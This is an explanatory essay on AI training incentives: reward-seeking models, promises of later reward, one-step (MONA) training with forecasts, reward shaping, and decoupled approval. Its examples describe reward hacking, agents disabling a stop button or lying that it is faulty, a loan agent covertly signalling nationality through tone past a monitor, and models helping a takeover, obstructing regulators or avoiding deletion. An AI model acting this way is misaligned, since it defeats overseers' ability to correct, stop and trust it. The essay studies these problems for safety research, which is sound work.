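There is some experimental evidence that models can learn to seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the automated system that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version,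 the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

The copies learned about the grader by reading documents, and nobody rewarded them for acting on what they read, so a belief about who would reward what was enough to change their behaviour. Someone offering a reward far in the future would need beliefs to have this effect. But the documents described an ordinary grader scoring the task at hand. A model that responds to such a grader may still ignore a reward that is ten years away, and safety training may reduce the effect.

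It is less clear that a model should expect to be rewarded. Once the other system is in power, it gains nothing by rewarding its helpers. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a man stranded in the desert who promises a driver money for a lift but has no reason to pay once he reaches town. Redwood Research discusses it for an agent whose separate actions would have to cooperate to seize control of the reward. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that don't repay such help. But Redwood Research thinks repaying it would take so few resources that slight regard for the helpers, or a habit of honouring good bargains, would be enough. The system in power would also have to judge who had helped, because if it rewarded every model alike, each would do better to leave the risks to the others.

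What a model expects may also depend on how it behaves when it thinks training is over. A model that slacks off whenever it believes this will sometimes be wrong and score badly, so Redwood Research thinks training may favour models that always act as though they were still in training, however strong the evidence against it. Such a model would look for the most likely way its action could still earn a reward. Because it would judge what is likely from its past training, it should think of familiar graders before distant ones.

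The best reason to doubt that long-delayed rewards would motivate models is that most models' scores in training never depended on what happened years later. Redwood Research therefore expects many reward-seeking models not to care about events that far off. It speculates that models that care about reward no matter when it arrives might act much like schemers, which perform well in training to gain power later.

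### Better evidence, less control

Waiting lets an overseer judge an action better, because she can see its results. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* builds on this by proposing that developers commit now to compensating AI systems that cooperate with humans when they could have helped other AIs take over. Its authors say they deliberately argue for this strongly, to provoke disagreement. The payment would come after the "singularity", a period of explosive technological change, when the authors expect that checking what each system did and rewarding it will take very few resources. The mechanism is the same as in the back-door example, but here humans make the later payment.

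However, the value of the promise depends on how likely the developers are to still be in charge. Suppose that the developers and a rival each promise 10 units for loyalty. If the model estimates a 70 per cent chance that the developers will control rewards later and a 20 per cent chance that the rival will, siding with the developers is worth 7 units and siding with the rival 2. If the odds are reversed, siding with the rival is worth more. Redwood Research warns that models which expect the developers to lose control may follow incentives to help push them out.

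A promise of this kind also gives the model a stake in who holds power. If the developers promise it 10 units of reward and will give them only if they stay in charge, every 10-point rise in their chances raises the model's expected reward by 1 unit. It would gain by helping them fend off an attack, but also by obstructing a regulator or a new board that might cancel the reward. If the developers can revise its score, it gains by preventing a downward revision for as long as the record exists. If they deliver the reward through a training update, they must still have the model, so it has a reason to avoid deletion. Such promises therefore bring back most of the long-term incentives that one-step training was meant to remove.

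A forecast-based reward avoids this problem because the developers give it on the day of the action. It doesn't stop other people from offering rewards for later outcomes. The gardener who was paid on planting day can still be tempted by someone who promises him more money in eight years if the tree's roots crack the homeowner's wall.

The case for using late rewards anyway is that a reward-seeking model does well only at what it thinks someone will measure. For example, its safety research may look convincing today but turn out worthless later. Redwood Research suggests that developers could get better work by basing some rewards on long-term measurements. If the model doesn't care about distant results, developers might chain short-term forecasts together so that the model is rewarded for each one soon.

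One drawback is that a model which learns to value long-term results may also respond more to outsiders who promise it later payment, because training on late rewards could remove the short-sightedness that makes those promises ineffective. A model that games a long-term measurement might also do more damage than one that games a short-term score. Redwood Research concludes that long-term incentives should probably not make up most of a model's incentives.

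### Protecting a model from outside offers

Redwood Research's central response is to satisfy the models. Developers would give them most of the reward they want as long as they appear to cooperate, which would give the models a reason to prefer that developers stay in control. In the code-review example, the model would already have its 1 unit. If more reward meant almost nothing to it, a 20 per cent chance of 10 more would not be worth much risk. The approach depends on the model wanting only a limited amount of reward, because a model that always wanted more would take the unit and still keep quiet about the back door if it could do so unseen. Redwood Research calls the idea speculative and does not expect it to work indefinitely as models improve. A satisfied model might also be less useful, or give more weight to any ambitious goals it has besides reward.

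Developers could instead make a model more confident that they will stay in control. If the code reviewer thought the other system had a 5 per cent chance of winning, it would expect only 0.5 units from staying silent. But this would plant a false belief, and a model that is wrong about who is likely to hold power will give poor advice on strategy. Redwood Research would mainly consider it for models that only monitor other models.

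A more ambitious proposal is to train models to respond only to incentives that the developers administer. Several copies would train in situations that look identical, each under a reward function designed by a different person, and the developers would deploy only the copy trained under their own function. That copy loses reward whenever it acts on a guess about what someone else wants, so training should teach it not to. The developers would have to pay for the extra training and convince the models that the arrangement was real.

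Developers could also read a model's written reasoning, or use tools that examine its internal workings, to check whether it is considering payments from outsiders. They could then reject those outputs or train against that reasoning. Rejecting an output wastes the work that went into it. Training against the reasoning risks teaching the model to hide it, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the tools may then stop being informative.

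An easier precaution for monitors is to have the software delete the record of each decision, so that nobody can later train on that decision to reward it. Redwood Research thinks developers would lose little, because they could run the monitor again on the same material if they needed to correct a mistake. Deletion does not prevent other kinds of reward, however, because a future party that could reconstruct the situation well enough to simulate it would not need the record.

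Redwood Research would put about 5 per cent of the work on reward-seeking and similar motives into studying manipulation by outsiders, and about 30 per cent into preventing or correcting those motives. Its questions for future experiments include whether models trained to seek reward consider how their monitoring decisions affect who will later control their rewards, and how they respond to the possibility that they are in a simulation.

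## One-step training against an accurate forecast

An agent trained on a forecast-based reward collects nothing later, but the forecaster still has to estimate later outcomes to set that reward. If she predicts the later rewards perfectly, the agent makes the same choices as one whose training credits it with every later reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in an appendix, as evidence that one-step training need not make an agent useless. The proof also implies a limit on how much one-step training can protect against a flawed reward.

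### The stop button

Suppose an agent has five tasks, each worth 1 point, and can work on the first one now. Its overseer will probably press a stop button partway through the other four, so on average the agent would finish two of them. Working on the first task therefore earns 1 point now and an average of 2 later. The agent could instead use this time to disable the button, which it can reach only now. It would then earn nothing now but finish all four later tasks and earn 4 points.

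Full-horizon training adds up present and later points. Working earns 3 in total and disabling the button earns 4, so the agent learns to disable the button. One-step training without a forecast counts only present points. Working earns 1 and disabling the button earns 0, so the agent works. It would also skip anything useful that earns points only later.

The overseer adds a forecast of later points to each action's reward. If the forecast is accurate, working earns 1 + 2 = 3 and disabling the button earns 0 + 4 = 4. The agent therefore disables the button, even though its training doesn't count rewards from later steps. The forecaster did her job correctly, because she was asked to predict points and disabling the button does lead to more points.

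A more careful forecaster considers what the button is for and gives no credit for disabling it. Working still earns 3 and disabling earns 0, so the agent works. But the agent might tell her that the button is faulty and would wipe the finished work. If she believes this, she will see disabling the button as a repair and give credit for the 4 later points. The agent will then disable it. If she instead credits the 4 points in proportion to how likely she thinks the fault is, disabling earns more than working once she puts that likelihood above 75 per cent.

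| Training | Working | Disabling the button | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full horizon** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Disables the button |
| **One step, no forecast** | 1 | 0 | Works |
| **One step, accurate forecast of points** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Disables the button |
| **One step, forecaster gives no credit for disabling** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | Works |
| **One step, same forecaster, persuaded that the button is faulty** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Disables the button |

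### Why an accurate forecast restores the whole horizon

Full-horizon training and the accurate forecast give the same totals in this example, and Theorem C.3 of the MONA paper shows that they lead to equally good choices in general. Write π* for the best policy over the whole horizon and v*(s) for the future reward it can expect from state s. Farquhar and colleagues call a forecast ideal if the approval for an action a in state s is

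rA(s, a) = E[ v*(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows and E averages over the states that might follow. The theorem says that one-step training on rI + rA, with this approval, yields a policy that is optimal over the whole horizon. The proof works backwards from the end:

1. At the last step nothing follows, so the one-step agent and π* both simply take the largest immediate reward. The one-step agent earns v* there.
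2. One step earlier, the one-step agent picks the action with the largest rI + E[v*(s′)]. It will in fact earn v*(s′) when it arrives, as step 1 showed, so this sum is the true total for each action. The action that π* would take is among the options, so π* cannot do better.
3. The same argument applies to the step before that, and so on back to the start.

Farquhar and colleagues prove this in one line, because the rule in step 2 is the Bellman equation, the standard condition for an optimal policy. They describe the result as an existence proof that, with good enough approval, one-step training can find the best policy for any task.

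"Best" here means best by the measured reward. If exploiting a flaw in that reward yields more reward over many steps, the optimal policy exploits it, and so does the one-step agent with the ideal forecast. This is consistent with Theorem 3.1, under which the agent has no control incentive on later states. Once it has disabled the button and received its 4 points, it gains nothing if the button stays disabled. In practice this doesn't change its choice, because an accurate forecaster would have given it fewer than 4 points if she expected somebody to repair the button that evening.

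### Learning from an expert who never cheats

A designer will rarely know the best policy, but she may have an expert whose future reward she can estimate. The approval for an action is then the future reward that the expert, with policy π, could expect to earn from the resulting state. Theorem C.4 shows that a one-step agent trained with this approval earns at least as much as the expert from every state.

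To see why, suppose the agent chooses one action and the expert takes over from there. The agent picks the action that gives the highest total reward when the expert follows, and the expert's own action is one of the options, so the total is at least what the expert would have earned alone. If the agent chooses the second action in the same way, the total cannot fall, by the same reasoning. Repeating this until the agent makes every choice proves the theorem, which textbooks call policy improvement. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitating the expert as "0-step" improvement and MONA as one step, which is why they think MONA could produce superhuman agents when imitation could not.

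This improvement may consist of cheating, even if the expert is honest. Suppose the expert in the stop-button example would never disable the button. If he takes over after the agent has worked on the first task, he earns 2 more points on average before the overseer stops him. If he takes over after the agent has disabled the button, he works through all four tasks and earns 4. The forecast total is therefore 4 points for disabling the button and 3 for working (1 for the first task plus 2 more), so the agent learns to disable the button, which the expert would never do.

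The Camera Dropbox forecast assumed a well-behaved policy, which had nothing to gain from a blocked camera. The honest worker, however, gains from a disabled button without doing anything wrong himself. An overseer who forecasts how well an honest person would do next is therefore protected only against hacks that such a person could not profit from without joining in.

### Paying for the change in a forecast

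An overseer can reward the agent with the change in her forecast instead of the forecast itself. She predicts the total points for the whole job before and after each action, and the reward is the difference. At the start of the stop-button example, she expects 3 points. If the agent works, she still expects 3, so the reward is 0. If it disables the button, she expects 4, so the reward is 1. Subtracting the earlier forecast takes the same amount from every action's reward, so the gap between the options stays the same and a one-step agent's choices do not change.

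If training adds up these rewards over several steps, nearly everything cancels. With forecasts F₀, F₁, F₂ and F₃, the sum is

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + (F₃ − F₂) = F₃ − F₀.

The rewards form a telescoping sum, so the total is the last forecast minus the first, however the forecasts moved in between. The overseer made the first forecast before the agent acted, so the agent can affect its total reward only through the last one.

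Suppose the agent exaggerates its progress, which raises the overseer's forecast from 3 to 4, and the overseer notices at the next step and lowers it back to 3. Full-horizon training credits the exaggeration with both the +1 and the later −1, so the agent gains nothing by fooling the overseer briefly. One-step training rewards the exaggeration, because it credits it with the +1 and assigns the −1 to the next action. However, full-horizon training also gives the agent a reason to plan over many steps for a high final forecast.

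If the overseer makes the last forecast after the results are in, the forecast equals the observed outcome. The agent's total reward is then that outcome minus a constant, so the agent has the same incentives as under an outcome-based reward. It would disable the button, because doing so gives a total of 4 − 3 rather than 3 − 3. If the episode ends before anyone knows the results, the agent gains by making the last forecast as favourable as possible, whether or not it is accurate.

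This arithmetic underlies a standard technique, potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem it solves. If a designer rewards a football-playing agent for touching the ball, the agent may touch it, back off and touch it again instead of trying to win. Under Ng and colleagues' method the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward, where Φ is any estimate of how promising a state is, so backing off costs roughly what touching earned. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total as

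G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where G is the ordinary total and T is the number of steps. If the last forecast term vanishes, the two totals differ only by a constant, and the best policies stay the same.

In this version Φ estimates only the reward still to come, so it should be zero when the episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this as a requirement, because without it the best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same. Under this requirement, the agent can't gain by inflating the final forecast, and an overseer who follows it can't use Φ to reward the agent for anything that happens after the episode.

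The guarantee also applies to the discounted sum of shaping rewards, not to single steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that an agent moving in a circle earns no shaping reward. Single moves around the circle can earn reward, but looping cannot increase the discounted sum. A one-step agent gets credit only for single moves, so its protection comes from the quality of the forecast, not from shaping rewards cancelling over time.

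### Counting the forecast at every step

The overseer might add up the forecasts themselves instead of their changes, which causes a worse problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix what a person wants for its own sake with what she values because it leads there. They call this conflating reward and value. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

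(1 − β)·r + β·V*,

where r is the true reward and V* is the value function of the best policy, adjusted for its average reward.

Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. From the common state, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state.

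With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 points over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

On a scale where the common state has a value of 0, the stepping stone nonetheless has a value of about 97, close to the goal's 99. Suppose the designer's reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent a forecast of this value. The stepping stone then gives a reward of −0.97 + 2.91 = 1.94 at each step, and the goal still gives about 100. Going round the full cycle averages only about 1.0 per step, so the agent stays on the stepping stone and never reaches the goal again. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, this happens once M is large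 enough and ε small enough.

A one-step agent with the same forecast correctly moves off the stepping stone, because its forecast future is worth 99 if it moves and 97 if it stays. An agent rewarded only for the change in the forecast also moves, because staying leaves the forecast unchanged. The error comes from rewarding the agent for the same good prospects again at every step.

When Farquhar and colleagues extend MONA to longer horizons, they avoid this by summing the immediate rewards for several steps and adding the approval once, at the end. Training that sums a judge's ratings of every step lacks this safeguard.

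Marklund and colleagues argue that ordinary methods for learning rewards from people can confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want for its consequences. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The usual method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it, but they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. If each clip is a single move, and people judge by reward plus expected future reward, then the method learns the value function, up to a constant. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst possible policy for almost any worthwhile goal. At ε = 0.01, this requires only that M exceed about 1.01.

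Some of the examples they collect from real training runs look like this:

- In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a reward learned from people stayed at the top rung indefinitely.
- In a boat race, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the lap.
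- Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle in 1998 that earned reward for moving closer to its destination. It circled the destination without arriving.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists teach these patients to delay their rituals for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's reward includes credit for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

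Shutdown can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a person ultimately wants the agent to shut itself down, and her feedback rewards each step towards doing so. An agent that collects this reward at every step may stay on to keep taking those steps. The usual argument about shutdown concerns an agent that stays on to pursue another goal, but this agent would stay on because of a reward meant to make it shut down.

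The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They think the danger is greatest when the real goal gives a high reward but is hard to return to, while an intermediate state on the way to it is easy to return to. The cases from games are mild, and a developer who notices an agent stuck on a ladder will fix the reward.

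One remedy is to learn the reward and the forecast separately. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a model that scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state, and learns both from people's choices. Another remedy is to penalise each action by how much worse it is than the best available one. The best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent gains nothing by loitering. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2024) found this preserves the best policies when the scores are exact. When the scores were approximate, agents that maximised them over whole episodes did poorly.

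### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo set out the case against one-step training in 2020, five years before the MONA paper, and Rohin Shah, later that paper's senior author, replied. Ngo's central claim was that if the ideal approval for an action is its expected total reward, an agent scores well by working out which actions lead to high totals, just as it would under full-horizon training. Shah agreed, and also agreed that one-step training probably does not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead.

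Ngo also showed that the equivalence runs in the other direction. For any approval M(s, a) there is an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best under full-horizon training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest approval available in s′).

With γ = 1, the accurate forecast gives 3 − 2 = 1 for working and 4 − 4 = 0 for disabling the stop button, which are the original rewards. The forecaster who gives no credit for disabling the button still approves of working afterwards, at 4 points, so her approval gives 0 − 4 = −4 for disabling it. This is equivalent to subtracting 4 points from the agent's reward for disabling the button and then training it over the full horizon.

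So a designer who could specify the right penalty in advance would not need one-step training. Shah replied that people usually can't, and that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe rewarding, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. In the boat race, the designers did not foresee the boat steering in circles when they wrote the reward, but nobody would have approved of it. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices the circling could also penalise it under ordinary training.

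The stepping-stone example partly supports Shah. Mixing 3 per cent of the forecast into the reward gave the worst possible behaviour when training added up the reward over many steps, but the same forecast did no harm in one-step training. However, the example assumes that the forecast is right. In the stop-button case, a false belief about one action is enough to change the agent's choice.

Another participant in the discussion thought that a dangerous plan would require many separate approval judgements to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo replied that the judgements are not separate, because the supervisor asks of every action whether it will lead to something good. If she is mistaken about what is good, or if the agent has misled her, she will be wrong in the same direction each time. The Camera Dropbox experiment used random noise, so it did not test errors of this kind.

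Ngo's second objection was that one-step training requires the supervisor to predict the result of each action. Under ordinary training she only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions led to it. If the agent sends an email under one-step training, she must judge it at once instead of giving it 0 and rewarding the agent after seeing the reply. Ngo thought that having to understand the merits of every Go move before training on it would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

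Shah replied that somebody has to make the prediction, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action, and that he would prefer the agent not be the one to make it. He hoped that the overseer could be stronger than the agent, for example by combining a person with many AI assistants or having two AI systems debate in front of her. The agent could then surpass any single human without surpassing its overseer. He conceded that one-step training helps much less when the agent is stronger than the overseer.

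Ngo's argument about manipulation combines these two objections. Using his example of the propaganda novel, he doubted that a forecast could be detailed enough to judge ordinary plans but too vague to reproduce a manipulative one, because honest engineering depends on details at least as much as persuasion does. To reward an agent for making a particular bolt, the supervisor must foresee, months ahead, that the rocket will need it. This is a strong argument against one-step training for very intricate tasks, but it assumes that the supervisor must imagine everything the agent will do. She might instead approve the bolt because it follows a design that engineers have already checked.

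Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training differ if the agent can tamper with its own score. A full-horizon agent will steer towards situations where it can tamper, while a one-step agent learns at most that tampering raises its score in a situation it is already in. He gave this little weight because he doubted that an agent would discover tampering by chance, and so thought that any agent that tampered must already have wanted to. But the Camera Dropbox agents had no prior wishes, and ordinary training still taught them to block the camera. This shows that training can create the habit, though their environment was a tiny grid where chance discoveries are easy.

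Shah suggested that he and Ngo mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. He thought they often can, through habits and rules of thumb, as when most people, without calculating anything, reject killing one patient to save five with his organs. Ngo broadly agreed that this was their main disagreement. In the stop-button example, the forecaster who gives no credit for disabling the button is following such a rule. If all approval were an estimate of points, she would give the accurate forecast, and the agent would disable the button.

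### Whose reasoning governs the choice

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) formalizes the idea that reasoning moves from the agent to the overseer. It concerns Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of you and you may take one or both. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

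Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already inside, and whatever they contain, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because people who do so usually find the million. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

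Now suppose that an overseer scores an agent by how much money she thinks it has made. Oesterheld asks whether the agent's reasoning in seeking the highest score or the overseer's reasoning in setting it determines how many boxes the agent takes, and finds that this depends on what the overseer looks at.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer counts the money before she scores the agent. Knowing which boxes the agent took then adds nothing to her estimate, so the score depends on what was in the boxes. A causal agent takes both boxes because it reasons that their contents are fixed, while an evidential agent takes one. The overseer's own decision theory makes no difference.

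In the other version, the overseer never sees the money and judges from the choice alone, so what the agent chooses depends on her decision theory and not on its own. If she reasons evidentially, she gives one box a score of 900,000 and two boxes 101,000. Both kinds of agent take one box, because the choice now directly causes the score. If she reasons causally, she assumes the million is equally likely to be there whatever the agent does, so two boxes always score 1,000 more and both kinds of agent take both.

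| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal agent, causal overseer** | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| **Causal agent, evidential overseer** | Two boxes | One box |
| **Evidential agent, causal overseer** | One box | Two boxes |
| **Evidential agent, evidential overseer** | One box | One box |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer must have her set the reward before she learns anything new about the world. He expects that this makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. If she instead looks at both the choice and its results, the designers have to make sure that she and the agent reason in the same way. He also reports that Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer of an approval-directed agent looks only at the action and not at its consequences.

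For forecast-based rewards in general, this means that when an overseer scores an action before its outcome is known, the overseer, rather than the agent, predicts the outcome and chooses how to weigh the options. However, the result covers only a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and Oesterheld leaves open whether it extends to sequences of decisions. It also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so an agent in his model cannot mislead her about a faulty button. The result does not show what happens when an agent can do so.

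### What moving the planning gains

One-step training moves the planning from the agent to the forecaster, who can explain it. Under full-horizon training, the agent that disables the button may never give a reason. Training made the action more likely because it led to more points. The persuaded forecaster's reason is that the button is faulty, which her colleagues can test by pressing it. They can also ask what she values, compare her forecasts with someone else's and overrule her before the agent gets its reward.

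The agent also has less reason to learn strategies that nobody understands. If it explains its action before the overseer judges it, she can recognise good plans more easily, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The false report about the button is an example of such hacking.

An agent trained this way can do little better than its forecaster allows. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tried replacing the original experiment's exact forecast with a learned one. The best calibrated version produced no reward hacking, but the agent pushed in one box, as intended, only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the exact forecast. These were small pilot runs, and the paper attributes the poor result to too little training. It concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build forecasters that predict far enough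 ahead without bringing back reward hacking. A learned forecaster may also be harder to question than a person, since if it is a large neural network trained to predict points, it could be as difficult to inspect as the agent.

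## Forecasts made by models, markets and simulations

How well approval protects against reward hacking depends on the method that produces it. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe. At the safe end, the overseer imagines where an action will lead. At the other end, she waits to see where it led and rewards it accordingly, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval depends more on real results further down the list. Farquhar and colleagues expect this dependence to raise the measured reward, partly through hacks, and to produce strategies that people find harder to understand. They did not test all six methods, so the order rests mostly on argument.

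Their loan task is useful for comparing the methods. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that uses income and expenses averages 0.4, while one whose summary secretly hints at nationality can average 1. Under each method, training favours whichever summary gets higher approval.

### The overseer's own prediction

In the safest method, the overseer asks how she would finish the task herself if the agent handed it over now. She sees the application and the summary, and approves of the summary to the extent that it would help her decide. A hint about nationality does not raise her approval, because she would not use it. The agent can gain only by writing a summary that helps her, or one that she thinks would help her. However, the agent gets no credit for starting anything she could not finish. If it opens a proof with a technique she doesn't know, she will not approve of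 the first line, however good it is.

Farquhar and colleagues consider this too strict for most purposes, since people can often judge a plan that they could not carry out. They expect another method to suit most cases, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. She can then approve of the proof's first line if the agent convinces her that it knows how the proof will continue. The agent therefore gains by influencing her opinion of its abilities as well as of the action. Their main experiments used this kind of approval, since a model rated the agent's tests before the agent had written any code.

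The overseer does not have to rate every action herself. She can write her approval as a formula, train a model on people's preferences, or have an AI system check each step against written principles. She can also spend a long time on a forecast, because training can happen after the agent has acted. The agent cannot wait a month for a research team's opinion while it works, but a developer can store records of what it did and train it on them later.

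### A prediction market that pays for a hack

An overseer who wants a better forecast than her own can commission a research team or open a prediction market. Traders in the market buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of the event's probability. The agent's plans then have to make sense to the traders, even if the overseer doesn't understand them.

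Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in the loan task. Suppose that for each application, the overseer opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if the agent's decision is correct. A plain summary leads to a correct decision 70 per cent of the time, so its contract trades at about 70 cents. Now suppose the agent's summaries happen to describe Welsh applicants, who are marked "accept" in the data, slightly more warmly than English ones. The decision step can learn to use that difference even under one-step training, because each decision earns its own reward.

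A trader who compares old summaries with old results notices that the agent is usually right when a summary has a clear tone, and he doesn't have to know that the tone stands for nationality. He buys the contracts for such summaries until they cost 85 cents, and the overseer turns the price into an approval of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A plain summary, with a price of 70 cents, gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training therefore makes the tone clearer, the decisions become more accurate, and the price rises again. The agent has learned a two-step hack, although training never passed a reward from the second step to the first.

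Lindner thought that a person who foresaw the reward would be unlikely to miss the improper means of getting it. In a market, however, the trader knows that the reward will be high and the overseer knows that using nationality is wrong, but neither knows both.

The traders also have no reason to tell the overseer how a result came about, because they make money only by predicting it correctly. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone hires another person whose interests differ from hers and whose work she cannot fully check. The overseer could change the contract so that it pays only if she would endorse the decision after a full investigation. But somebody would then have to investigate to settle the contract, and an undetected hack would still pay out as a success. An AI model trained to predict rewards could cause the same trouble as the traders.

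### Playing the task out

The overseer can finish the task herself instead of predicting the result. She takes over where the agent stopped, in a detailed simulator or the real environment, and uses the reward she gets as the agent's approval. The agent then gains nothing by preparing a hack that she would almost certainly not complete, but it still has a reason to prepare one that she might complete without noticing, and to nudge her toward it.

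Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They replaced the overseer with a frozen model, one that training never changes. The model read the agent's summary and accepted or rejected the application, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent's own training was still one-step. When the researchers repeated the nationality swap from the main experiment, the loan decisions depended on nationality, unlike the MONA agent's decisions in the main experiment.

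The agent had learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summaries. A transcript from the ordinary training runs shows how this can look. A 38-year-old teacher with a master's degree, an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 asked for a $5,000 loan. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio and a stable profession. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and recommended checking her employment history. Neither summary mentions nationality, and her margin of $355 a year is consistent with either tone, so a monitor that reads only one summary has little reason to flag it.

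The hack returned because the summary's reward now included the later result. Suppose that the frozen model accepts the Welsh teacher half the time after a neutral summary and 90 per cent of the time after a warm one. Accepting her is correct, so the neutral summary earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average and the warm one earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One-step training can therefore reinforce the warm summary directly. In the main experiment, the summary's reward was only the monitor's penalty for alluding to nationality, so both summaries would have earned about the same.

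Freezing the second model removed the incentive for the agent's two steps to adapt to each other. Because the frozen model never changes, the agent cannot teach it a private code and has to use signals that already sway it, such as tone. Tone would probably sway a human reader as well. Showing human raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating also makes the reward depend on events after the action.

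The overseer can instead let the agent finish the task in the simulator and then rate what happened. If the simulator is perfect, the agent has much the same incentives as under ordinary training. An imperfect simulator gives some accidental protection, because the agent gains nothing by exploiting features of the world that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulator contains no email, training in it will not teach the agent to bribe a colleague by email. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, but point out that the designer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

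In the last method, the overseer lets the agent actually finish the task, observes the reward and does the same calculation as ordinary training. The agent then gains by influencing anything that leads to that reward, so one-step training has no benefit.

In the table, 0.4 and 1 follow from the design of the loan task, while 0.7 and 0.8 are made-up values for a hint that works imperfectly. The first two rows assume that the overseer overlooks the hint. If she noticed it, she would give the summary a lower score.

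| Where the approval comes from | What the agent gains by influencing | Plain summary | Summary with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer predicts how she would finish** | Her opinion of the action | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Overseer predicts how the agent would finish** | Her opinion of the action and of the agent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Prediction market or research team** | The forecasters' beliefs about the reward | 0.4 | 0.7 |
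| **Overseer or frozen model finishes in a simulator** | The choices of whoever finishes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Agent finishes in a simulator** | Everything that the simulator contains | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Agent finishes for real** | Everything up to the real reward | 0.4 | 1 |

### Decoupled approval

The roll-out with a frozen model resembles an older idea from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which addresses how to train agents that can interfere with their own feedback. Its example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and trains on her answers. The assistant might learn to change her preferences until she is easy to satisfy.

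One-step training does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent can work, which its supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 points to any rating on its way to the training software. If the agent gets a rating for whatever it has just done, working brings 1 and pressing brings 10, so it learns to press the button.

Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions at each step, independently and from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then uses her rating to change the probability of the action the agent asked about, not the one it carried out. If the agent presses the button with probability p, its questions about working receive an average rating of 1 + 10p, because the extra 10 points arrive whenever it is pressing the button. Its questions about pressing receive an average of 10p. Working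 is therefore rated 1 point higher on average for any p, so training makes the agent press the button less.

The general proof is short. Write a for the action the agent carries out, k for the one it asks about, and δ(s, k) for the supervisor's honest rating of k in state s. Tampering adds an amount c(s′), which depends on the state s′ that follows a. In the simplest algorithm, the average change to the policy is

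E[ δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k|s) ] + E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇log π(k|s) ],

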